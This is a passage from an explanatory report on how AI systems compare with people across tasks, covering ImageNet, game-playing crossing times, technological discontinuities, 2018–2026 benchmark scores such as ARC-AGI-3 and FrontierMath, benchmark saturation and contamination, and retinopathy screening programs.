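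The labels may also favour programs. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), in nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, the official label does not name what people consider the main object. Programs often predict the official label anyway, using features that people don't find important. They learned from 1.2 million labelled images, while the annotators saw 13 examples of each category, so the programs had far more chance to learn the labellers' habits. Allowing five guesses reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

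Later systems continued to make mistakes that people would find obvious. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large image classifier had made on a set of about 20,000 images. Any correct label for an image counts, but the classifier gets only one guess. The reviewers decided that in 298 cases the answer was correct, or the image or its label was too unclear to count. They judged that a person who knew the categories would easily spot about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes, such as labelling pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

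That leaves about 150 obvious mistakes, or fewer than one in a hundred images. A program can make these mistakes and still score better overall than a person, because people make many mistakes about dog breeds that programs avoid. But passing the 5.1% level in 2015 did not mean doing better than people on every kind of picture.

### Early dates and missing tasks

In the game studies, the dates for the top level come from well-documented matches and ratings, but the evidence for the beginner-level dates is much weaker. For chess, AI Impacts chose the unsourced chart that gives 1957 over the one that gives about 1950, partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range. With the earlier date, AI would have taken about 56 years to cross the range.

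IBM's share price rose by 15 points when the company showed Samuel's draughts program to its shareholders, which AI Impacts took as a weak sign that the program played at least as well as a beginner. The program was clearly past beginner level by 1962, when it beat Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later. Go programs reached beginner level sometime between 1968, when the first one appeared, and 1987, so they took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range.

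The StarCraft starting date comes from private conversations with people who write programs for the game, who thought a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. That was the original StarCraft, but AlphaStar played StarCraft II, so the 20 years cover two different games. The top level is also disputed. Many observers argued that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considered this mostly correct.

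ImageNet is the only task in the table for which AI Impacts tested untrained people itself. Speech recognition has a long series of error rates, but it can't serve as another case because none of the studies of telephone calls tested beginners.

The bigger problem is which tasks the table includes. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of the project last changed in October 2022, lists only five case studies and is marked as a stub. Machines eventually reached at least professional or trained level at every task in the table. Tasks where they have not reached that level have no crossing time, so they are left out, however long people have worked on them. The average crossing time for the remaining tasks will therefore be too short.

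Several tasks that researchers have attempted for decades were crossed late or have not been clearly crossed:

| Task | Early system | Latest standing in these sources |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1968 | Superhuman since 2017 |
| Summarising texts | 1958 | About average human level in 2019 |
| Transcribing telephone calls | before 1995 | Better than paid transcribers on Switchboard, but not clearly better than the best |
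| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | Most of seven systems no better than human graders |
| StarCraft | 1998 | Above 99.8% of rated players, below the best |
| Handling objects | – | Below people except in specific tasks |

The retinopathy entry comes from Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, and the entries for summarising and handling objects come from the project *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. IBM's 1958 program picked out important sentences by counting words, and by the project's dates such programs did not reach beginner level until 2005. Google's PEGASUS, which writes new sentences, reached human level in December 2019. The project rated summarising as only average because a 2019 study had found factual inconsistencies in 8% to 30% of machine-written summaries. PEGASUS is the newest summariser the project covers, so the rating is out of date for today's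 language models. The project's rating for handling objects is undated and may also be out of date.

AI took at least 47 years to reach beginner level at summarising, compared with almost none in chess. Going from beginner to average human level at summarising took another 14 years. The project does not give any date by which AI surpassed the best human summarisers, who would be hard to identify because summaries have no rating scale and readers disagree about which are best.

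### Whether later starts mean shorter crossings

In the table of crossing times, the later AI systems entered the human range at a task, the less time they generally took to cross it. The two tasks that began in the 1950s took 38 and 49 years, Go took somewhat over 30, StarCraft about 20 and ImageNet three. Only draughts and chess are out of order, and they started about a year apart. If start dates and crossing times were unrelated, an order at least this regular would occur by chance one time in 24.

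But that calculation assumes that a task could enter the table however long its crossing took. AI Impacts compiled the table in 2020, so a task whose crossing began in 2012 could appear only if it took eight years or less. The limit was 22 years for StarCraft and 33 years for Go (counting from 1987), and both took nearly that long. A task that reached beginner level in 2012 and takes as long as chess did will not enter such a table until 2061. The absence of these long crossings would produce much of the observed pattern even if crossings had not become shorter.

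Three of the five crossings ended between 2015 and 2018, when neural networks were improving quickly on many kinds of task. If one general advance finishes several crossings at about the same time, the crossings that started last will be the shortest. That is a real acceleration, but it happened at a particular time and doesn't mean that every later task will take less time than the one before.

The sample is too small and too selective to show whether AI systems are crossing the human range in less time than they used to. A fair test would list tasks when systems first reach beginner level and follow all of them, including those where progress stalls. The sample does show that crossing times vary widely. Draughts and chess programs started at about the same time, on similar computers, but their crossing times differ by about 11 years according to AI Impacts' dates, which are uncertain.

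### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts also studied whether progress tends to come in sudden jumps, which is a separate question from how long a crossing takes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measured each advance against the earlier trend. For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the size of a discontinuity in years is

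(new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − (years since the last value)

If a record rises by two points a year and then gains 200 points in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, the researchers extrapolated the growth rate instead. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was between 10 and 100 years and large if it was at least 100. They called it robust if they judged the new value to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

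Of 38 trends examined in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. In all, 63 events produced 88 such discontinuities, 39 of which were large. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT by weight in roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful.

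Some of the jumps depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further over many years, but their speed did not count towards the record until one could cross the ocean without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner.

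The two AI trends were chess ratings and ImageNet error rates, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. For chess this is fairly good evidence, because the Swedish list gave the researchers 34 years of ratings. ImageNet provides much less. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* had only two earlier contests for comparison. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between them, from 28.2% to 25.8%, and AlexNet lowered it to 16.4% a year later. By the formula, the discontinuity was

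(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years.

Even a perfect program would not have counted as a ten-year discontinuity on this measure. Cutting the error rate from 25.8% to zero equals less than 11 years of progress at 2.4 percentage points a year, and the formula then subtracts one year, leaving less than ten. AI Impacts also tried the logarithm of the error rate, which treats equal percentage reductions as equal progress. That measure would have shown a jump of more than ten years only if AlexNet's error rate had been below about 10%. The lack of a discontinuity therefore reflects the short record and the high threshold as well as the size of AlexNet's improvement.

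Grace also found that discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking. AlexNet fits the pattern, although its jump was too small to count as a discontinuity. Among systems that used no outside images, the best ImageNet error rate fell by 4.7 points the year after AlexNet and by another five the year after that, about twice the earlier rate.

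Rapid crossings do not require large jumps. ImageNet error took three years to fall from 19% to 5.1%. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, it would have taken about six years if error had kept falling by 2.4 points a year, or about 15 if it had kept falling by the same percentage each year. One year of progress is a poor basis for a forecast, but at either rate the ImageNet crossing would have been much shorter than the one in chess, even without AlexNet.

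The study's researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and about 32% of their trends had a large, robust discontinuity. Because of this selection, they described their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a later check on the study, estimated that about 4 in 50 technologies would have such a discontinuity, and its author suspected that even this was too high.

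AI Impacts' earlier *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considered whether a jump was likely when AI systems reach human level across most tasks. It put the default chance of a particular large jump quite low, and found the arguments for treating AI as an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The finished study led Grace to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She was cautious about AI in particular, since two trends "isn't very many". Neither trend was Go, where AlphaGo's rating rose about 30 times as fast as ratings in chess.

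## Benchmark scores of general-purpose models from 2018 to 2026

AlphaGo could only play Go, and the programs that won the ImageNet contest could only classify pictures. Since about 2020, many of the best scores on new tests have come from general-purpose language models rather than programs built for those tests. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems step by step. The same model can then answer questions, write programs or prove theorems.

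A model can therefore overtake people at a task without anyone having built a system for it. This also makes crossing times harder to compare with those for chess or Go. Researchers can try a new test on many existing models before publishing it, and they usually pick questions that the best of these models fail, because a test is of little use if scores are high from the start. A starting score near zero therefore reflects that choice as well as the difficulty of the subject.

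### Language tests from 2018 to 2023

GLUE, a set of nine English tests from 2018, included questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Developers further trained a separate copy of one pre-trained model for each test. Models passed GLUE's human baseline in 2019 and that of its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in early 2021, less than two years after SuperGLUE's release. Both baselines came from crowd workers with brief training, so neither represents the best readers.

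Later models could take different tests without a separate copy for each one. MMLU, a benchmark released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44% of them right in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86% in 2023. Experts in each subject would get an estimated 90%.

Mathematics scores started lower. In 2021 OpenAI gave a test of simple word problems to children aged nine to 12 and to a model trained for such problems. The children scored 60% and the model scored 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2023 OpenAI's best model could do that test easily, and it scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

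### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests contain abstract puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In May 2025 a leading model scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026 the top score was 84.6%, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra model.

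People who took ARC-AGI-2 averaged 60%, and at least two people solved each task, though not necessarily the same two each time. Models went from far below the human average to well above it in nine months. These figures don't include the best individual's score, so it is unknown whether models have passed it.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score also depends on efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rule for each level:

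level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players in each game. If that player needed 20 actions, a system that needed 25 would score 64%, and one that needed 40 would score 25%. Later levels of a game count more than earlier ones.

This makes the human standard stricter than it looks, since few people would match the second-best of ten players in game after game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, states in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games. But someone who solved every level with 20% more actions than the second-best player would score only 69%.

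ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.37% when it released the test in March 2026, and later revised this to 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information it retains. OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Raising the effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness, while its score with the second harness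 was above 98% at both settings.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticized the standard harness, arguing that an agent does best when it can remember what it has done. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own harness, almost five times its official 7.8%. The paper's title mentions only a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

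François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses written for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such harnesses may not help on new games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing companies' models, while the 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with its usual memory features. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra was better than a typical first-time player, less than six months after the best model had scored 0.50%, but it doesn't show how Astra would compare with people who had practised.

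### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch released it in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the best models, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Leading models at first solved under 2% of the problems. They improved quickly, and in July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder ones, called Tier 4. Most of the people who wrote them were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a question in their own field, then turned the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check.

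| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the first score as 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. This differs from 5% by less than one problem. The October score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the January score from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June score from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

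Part of the jump between January and June 2026 came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%. If it could get no credit on any of the faulty ones, it had solved 15 of about 29 sound problems, or about 52%. Its true level was therefore between 31% and 52%, and the rise to 88% was smaller than the table suggests, though still large.

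The corrected set has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones. These included the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and 量子位 reports that Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

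Nobody has measured how well people do on Tier 4. Epoch estimates only that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones several days. Every problem has an author who can solve it, but hardly any mathematician could solve problems from so many fields. Astra is almost certainly better than any single person at answering the whole set in a limited time, though this is an inference.

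Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives a human score for the easier problems. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists in eight teams had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could use the internet but not AI. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five questions (22%), less than one question more than the average team.

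The competition had a different mix of difficulty from the full test. Epoch adjusted for this and estimated the human level on the full test at roughly 30% to 50%. The same adjustment would have given o4-mini about 37%, but it scored only 19% on the full test, so the human estimate may also be much too high. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on these easier problems in June 2026, well above any of the estimates. More time would have helped the teams, so the comparison applies only to work done under a time limit.

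### Unsolved problems and written proofs

A score near 100% on FrontierMath does not mean a model can solve most open problems in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

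FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, so a model can earn credit without a valid argument. The First Proof project (2026) instead has experts grade full solutions to research problems. In October 2026, it gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems with solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra on its own solved seven. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built on Astra, solved nine. A system based on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none.

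*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best result in the previous round, in June, was six or seven out of ten. The graders in October still found weaknesses in the writing and judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Humans have solved each of these problems, but First Proof doesn't measure how many a single mathematician would solve in a day.

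### Mathematics and programming contests

Contests allow a better comparison with humans, because people and AI systems get the same new problems and many of the human scores are public. The International Mathematical Olympiad is for contestants under 20 and has six problems worth 42 points in total. The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. The AtCoder finals have two divisions, each with 12 of the world's best competitive programmers.

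| Contest | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad | Silver level, four of six problems | Gold level, below the five best people | Full marks, like seven people |
| Informatics Olympiad | 49th percentile | 98th percentile, sixth place | 535 points; best person 498 |
| ICPC finals | – | All 12 problems, enough for first place | – |
| AtCoder, open-ended problem | – | Second place | First place |
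| AtCoder, exact algorithms | – | – | First place, all five problems |

The mathematics results come from The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced full marks in 2026. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its solutions. The investor Deedy Das ran his own test of four other leading models on the same problems and reported full marks for all of them.

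With full marks, the models tied with the seven best of 666 contestants. Their scores can't show that they are superhuman, because the maximum is 42. Time also matters, since Google's system needed two to three days for the problems it solved in 2024, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

Programming contests left more room for scores to rise. OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the Informatics Olympiad in 2024 and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 contestants a year later (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). In 2026, a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes it as the first AI system known to beat the best person on a set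 of Informatics Olympiad problems.

AI systems therefore went from the middle of this field to above its best contestant in two years. Even contestants in the middle are far better than beginners, since they have to qualify in their own countries. The three results come from two developers' systems, so they show the progress of the best systems rather than of one project.

AtCoder's contestants are older and more experienced. In July 2026 OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the system solved two problems that none of the 12 human contestants did. It also won the open-ended division, although the organisers had picked a problem they hoped would suit people. A win by this margin against this field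 is strong evidence of superhuman performance at this kind of programming, even though luck can affect a single contest.

These systems varied in how general they were. OpenAI says it did not train its entries for particular contests. At the ICPC finals it used a group of general reasoning models, and GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems. Its AtCoder entry was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computation on each problem.

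The Nemotron system is closer to the older kind of specialised program, because most of its score on the 2025 Informatics Olympiad came from work aimed at programming contests rather than from the general model it started with. Ginsburg describes extra training on 22,000 selected programming problems, followed by a procedure that writes many solutions, tests them and improves the most promising. The extra training raised a smaller model's score from 130 to 291, and the procedure raised it to 468.

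### How quickly tests stop separating the best models

A benchmark can measure progress only while models get different scores on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest level the test allows. Models can score above humans on a benchmark before it saturates, or it can saturate while they still score below humans.

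The researchers compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. They first estimate how large a difference chance could produce in a test with n questions:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

They then compute

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

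That share depends on an unusual choice in the first formula, which divides by the square root of n where the ordinary standard error divides by n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%. The researchers' formula gives a standard error of about 10 points and a high index of 0.86, while the ordinary formula gives 2.3 points and a low index of 0.05. They chose their formula so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. When they tried the ordinary one, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of the study's five.

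The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum possible score, so a test on which five models were all stuck at 30% would count as saturated. The finding is better read as showing that the top models were hard to tell apart on about half of these tests than that they had mastered them.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old. This difference is not statistically significant, and the high share of the newest tests that had already saturated is more striking. Tests with more questions had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives the same score gap more weight when a test has more questions.

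Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that keeping test questions private delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a useful effect. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. The researchers warned that age could still explain some of this difference, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were generally older. They cited ARC-AGI as an expert-made test that had stayed unsaturated for a long time. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 90.4% on the second.

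### Contamination

Models train on so much text that it may include the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. A model can then score well by reproducing a memorized answer that a person would have to work out. Contamination could make AI seem to pass the human level earlier than it did.

OpenAI's models may have had an advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has some of the problems and solutions. For Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). If access had helped, one would expect a higher score on the problems OpenAI had, but the numbers are too small to prove that access made no difference.

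The later scores are stronger evidence. Anthropic has no access to the private problems, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI had never seen. Contamination through OpenAI's access can therefore explain at most a small part of the rise on Tier 4.

AI systems are less likely to have seen contest problems beforehand because the problems are new. AI companies received the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad problems only after the contestants had taken the exam. Ginsburg's system competed during the 2026 Informatics Olympiad under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

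Developers can train a model for a type of question even if the test uses new questions. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and The Decoder points out that the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the real ones. Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, fit this suspicion. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. But one small private test isn't enough to establish what Anthropic did, and ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

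In research mathematics, even the meaning of contamination is unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may copy a forgotten proof from an old paper, or it may combine known results in a new way, as mathematicians also do. A fixed list of problems with a fixed budget prevents companies from announcing only their successes, but it cannot show where a particular solution falls between these two cases.

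### Faulty questions

Errors in a test usually make AI seem weaker than it is, because a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. By June, Epoch had corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

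Those errors had probably misled people about the limits of the models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that GPT-5 could solve fewer than half of the problems even over many attempts, and that all the models Epoch had tried solved only 57% between them. Some of the remaining problems were certainly hard, but others may have been impossible to get right because the official answer was wrong.

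The same thing happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model's change to the code counts as correct if it passes the task's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues cite this as an example of scores that levelled off because of the test, not the models.

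OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which raised scores even as bad tests lowered them. The two errors don't simply cancel out, because a model could pass a bad test by remembering the original solution. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore a poor basis for dating when AI reached any particular level of programming skill.

### Why percentages distort the speed of progress

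Even on a flawless test, an increase from 50% to 60% need not represent the same improvement as one from 85% to 95%. Scores hardly change at the ends of the scale. Epoch AI notes that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. If a model improves steadily, its score will therefore stay near 0% for a long time, rise quickly, and then level off near 100%.

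Epoch's answer is to treat tests and models a little like chess players with Elo ratings. Every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D. A common S-shaped curve for the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s determines how steeply the score rises. With s = 1, equal steps in capability give these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
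|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but its score rises by 38 percentage points in each of the two middle steps and by only about 10 in each of the outer two.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed in 2026, but less on the capability scale than in percentage points. The best score rose by about nine percentage points a month from May 2025 to February 2026, then by 1.5 a month until September, a sixth of the earlier rate. On the capability scale, with s = 1, the rate fell from 0.58 to 0.18 units a month, about a third of what it had been.

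Each benchmark measures only a narrow range of capability, so Epoch combines many of them. Suppose a model scores 90% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one. With s = 1 for both tests, the hard one is about 5.1 units more difficult. A second model that scores 50% on the hard test is 2.9 units more capable than the first, even if it never took the easy one. The easy test would have shown little of this difference, because the second model would have scored 99% on it.

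The original analysis combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and Epoch publishes a regular version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading models' scores on the index have risen at a fairly steady rate. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. It estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Over nearly the same period, the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% to 97.6%. Scores on one test can therefore seem to jump while general progress continues at about its usual pace.

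Errors in the underlying benchmarks carry over to the index, for example when companies train their models for popular tests or when the tests have wrong answers. The index also depends on how each test was run; the harness alone changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Equal steps on the index represent equal improvements only if the assumed curve is right.

A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of the Tier 4 problems but scored only 7.8% with the standard harness on games that untrained people can solve. Two models with the same index score could have quite different strengths, and people could differ from models even more. The index doesn't show when AI passed people unless enough people take the same tests, and nobody has collected those scores for most of these benchmarks.

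## Performance outside the original test

A system that outperforms people on one test may lose its lead when conditions change, as speech recognisers have on noisy recordings. Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs is a good case for measuring this, because independent researchers have tested competing products on hundreds of thousands of photographs from ordinary patients. IBM's medical version of Watson had a different problem, which was that its new task had no agreed answers. Superhuman Go programs lost to opponents that looked for their weaknesses.

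### Sensitivity and specificity

Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of serious disease to a specialist. Two numbers describe how well a doctor or a program picks out these patients:

sensitivity = (sick patients flagged) / (all sick patients)

specificity = (healthy patients not flagged) / (all healthy patients)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A program that flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 healthy patients has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Most programs give each photograph a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch 97 sick patients but also flag 180 healthy ones, raising sensitivity to 97% and reducing specificity to 80%. A program is clearly better than a doctor only if it does better on one measure and at least as well on the other.

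### From 1996 to Google's 2016 result

Johnson took expert level to be 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the averages for 14 ophthalmologists who were each scored against the pooled verdict of several experts. The table compares each program with that level. Messidor-2 is a public set of 1,748 photographs from three French hospitals.

| Year | Sensitivity | Specificity | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
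| 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 301 images |
| 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% | 14,406 images |
| 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% | Messidor-2 |
| 2016 | 93.8% | 72.2% | Messidor-2 |
| 2016 (Google) | 96.1% | 93.9% | Messidor-2 |

Every program in the table had a higher sensitivity than the average expert, but the earlier ones raised far too many false alarms. The 1996 and 2007 tests were too different to conclude from the worse results in 2007 that programs had declined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the 1996 study compared its network with one ophthalmologist on a small set of images. The three Messidor-2 results are easier to compare. In those, the share of healthy eyes that programs wrongly flagged fell from 41% to 28% and then to 6%, so much of the improvement came in the last step.

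*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) described how Google took a convolutional network that had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures and trained it further on 128,175 retinal photographs. A group of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The system had to find "referable" cases, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling in the centre of the retina.

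Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each test photograph, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. With a stricter threshold than the table's, the system had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 98.5% on Messidor-2, both better than Johnson's expert level. On a larger American set, the figures were 90.3% and 98.1%.

The right answer was often uncertain, however. When most of the ophthalmologists grading a photograph in the American set called it referable, an average of 78% agreed, and they were unanimous in only a fifth of these cases. Gulshan and colleagues wanted a further test against experts who had not helped to develop the system.

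The main results also left out photographs too poor to grade fully, which made up 1,158 of the 9,946 in the American set. A clinic would still have to decide what to do with these patients. When the researchers counted these photographs as cases to refer, specificity at the more sensitive threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

### Seven programs at two veterans' hospitals

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven programs from other companies on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 US veterans. The images came from routine screening in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and the researchers removed none for poor quality. All seven programs had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere.

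The programs' sensitivity ranged from 50.98% to 85.90% and their specificity from 60.42% to 83.69%, measured against the hospitals' original grades. These figures are much lower than Google's, but the task was harder. The veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, so a single tiny bulge in a blood vessel is enough for a referral. The programs also had to flag photographs that nobody could grade.

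The original grades contained mistakes too, so three eye specialists regraded the images from 735 screening visits without seeing the earlier grades, and another specialist settled their disagreements. Measured against this better standard, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. One program did about as well on both measures. Two others caught more disease, with a sensitivity of 92.7%, but raised more false alarms. None was clearly better than the graders, because none matched them on one measure and beat them on the other.

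The results were worse for serious disease. In photographs clear enough to grade, the hospitals' graders missed no patient with moderate or worse retinopathy, but three of the seven programs did significantly worse. One missed 25.6% of patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which new blood vessels grow and can destroy sight.

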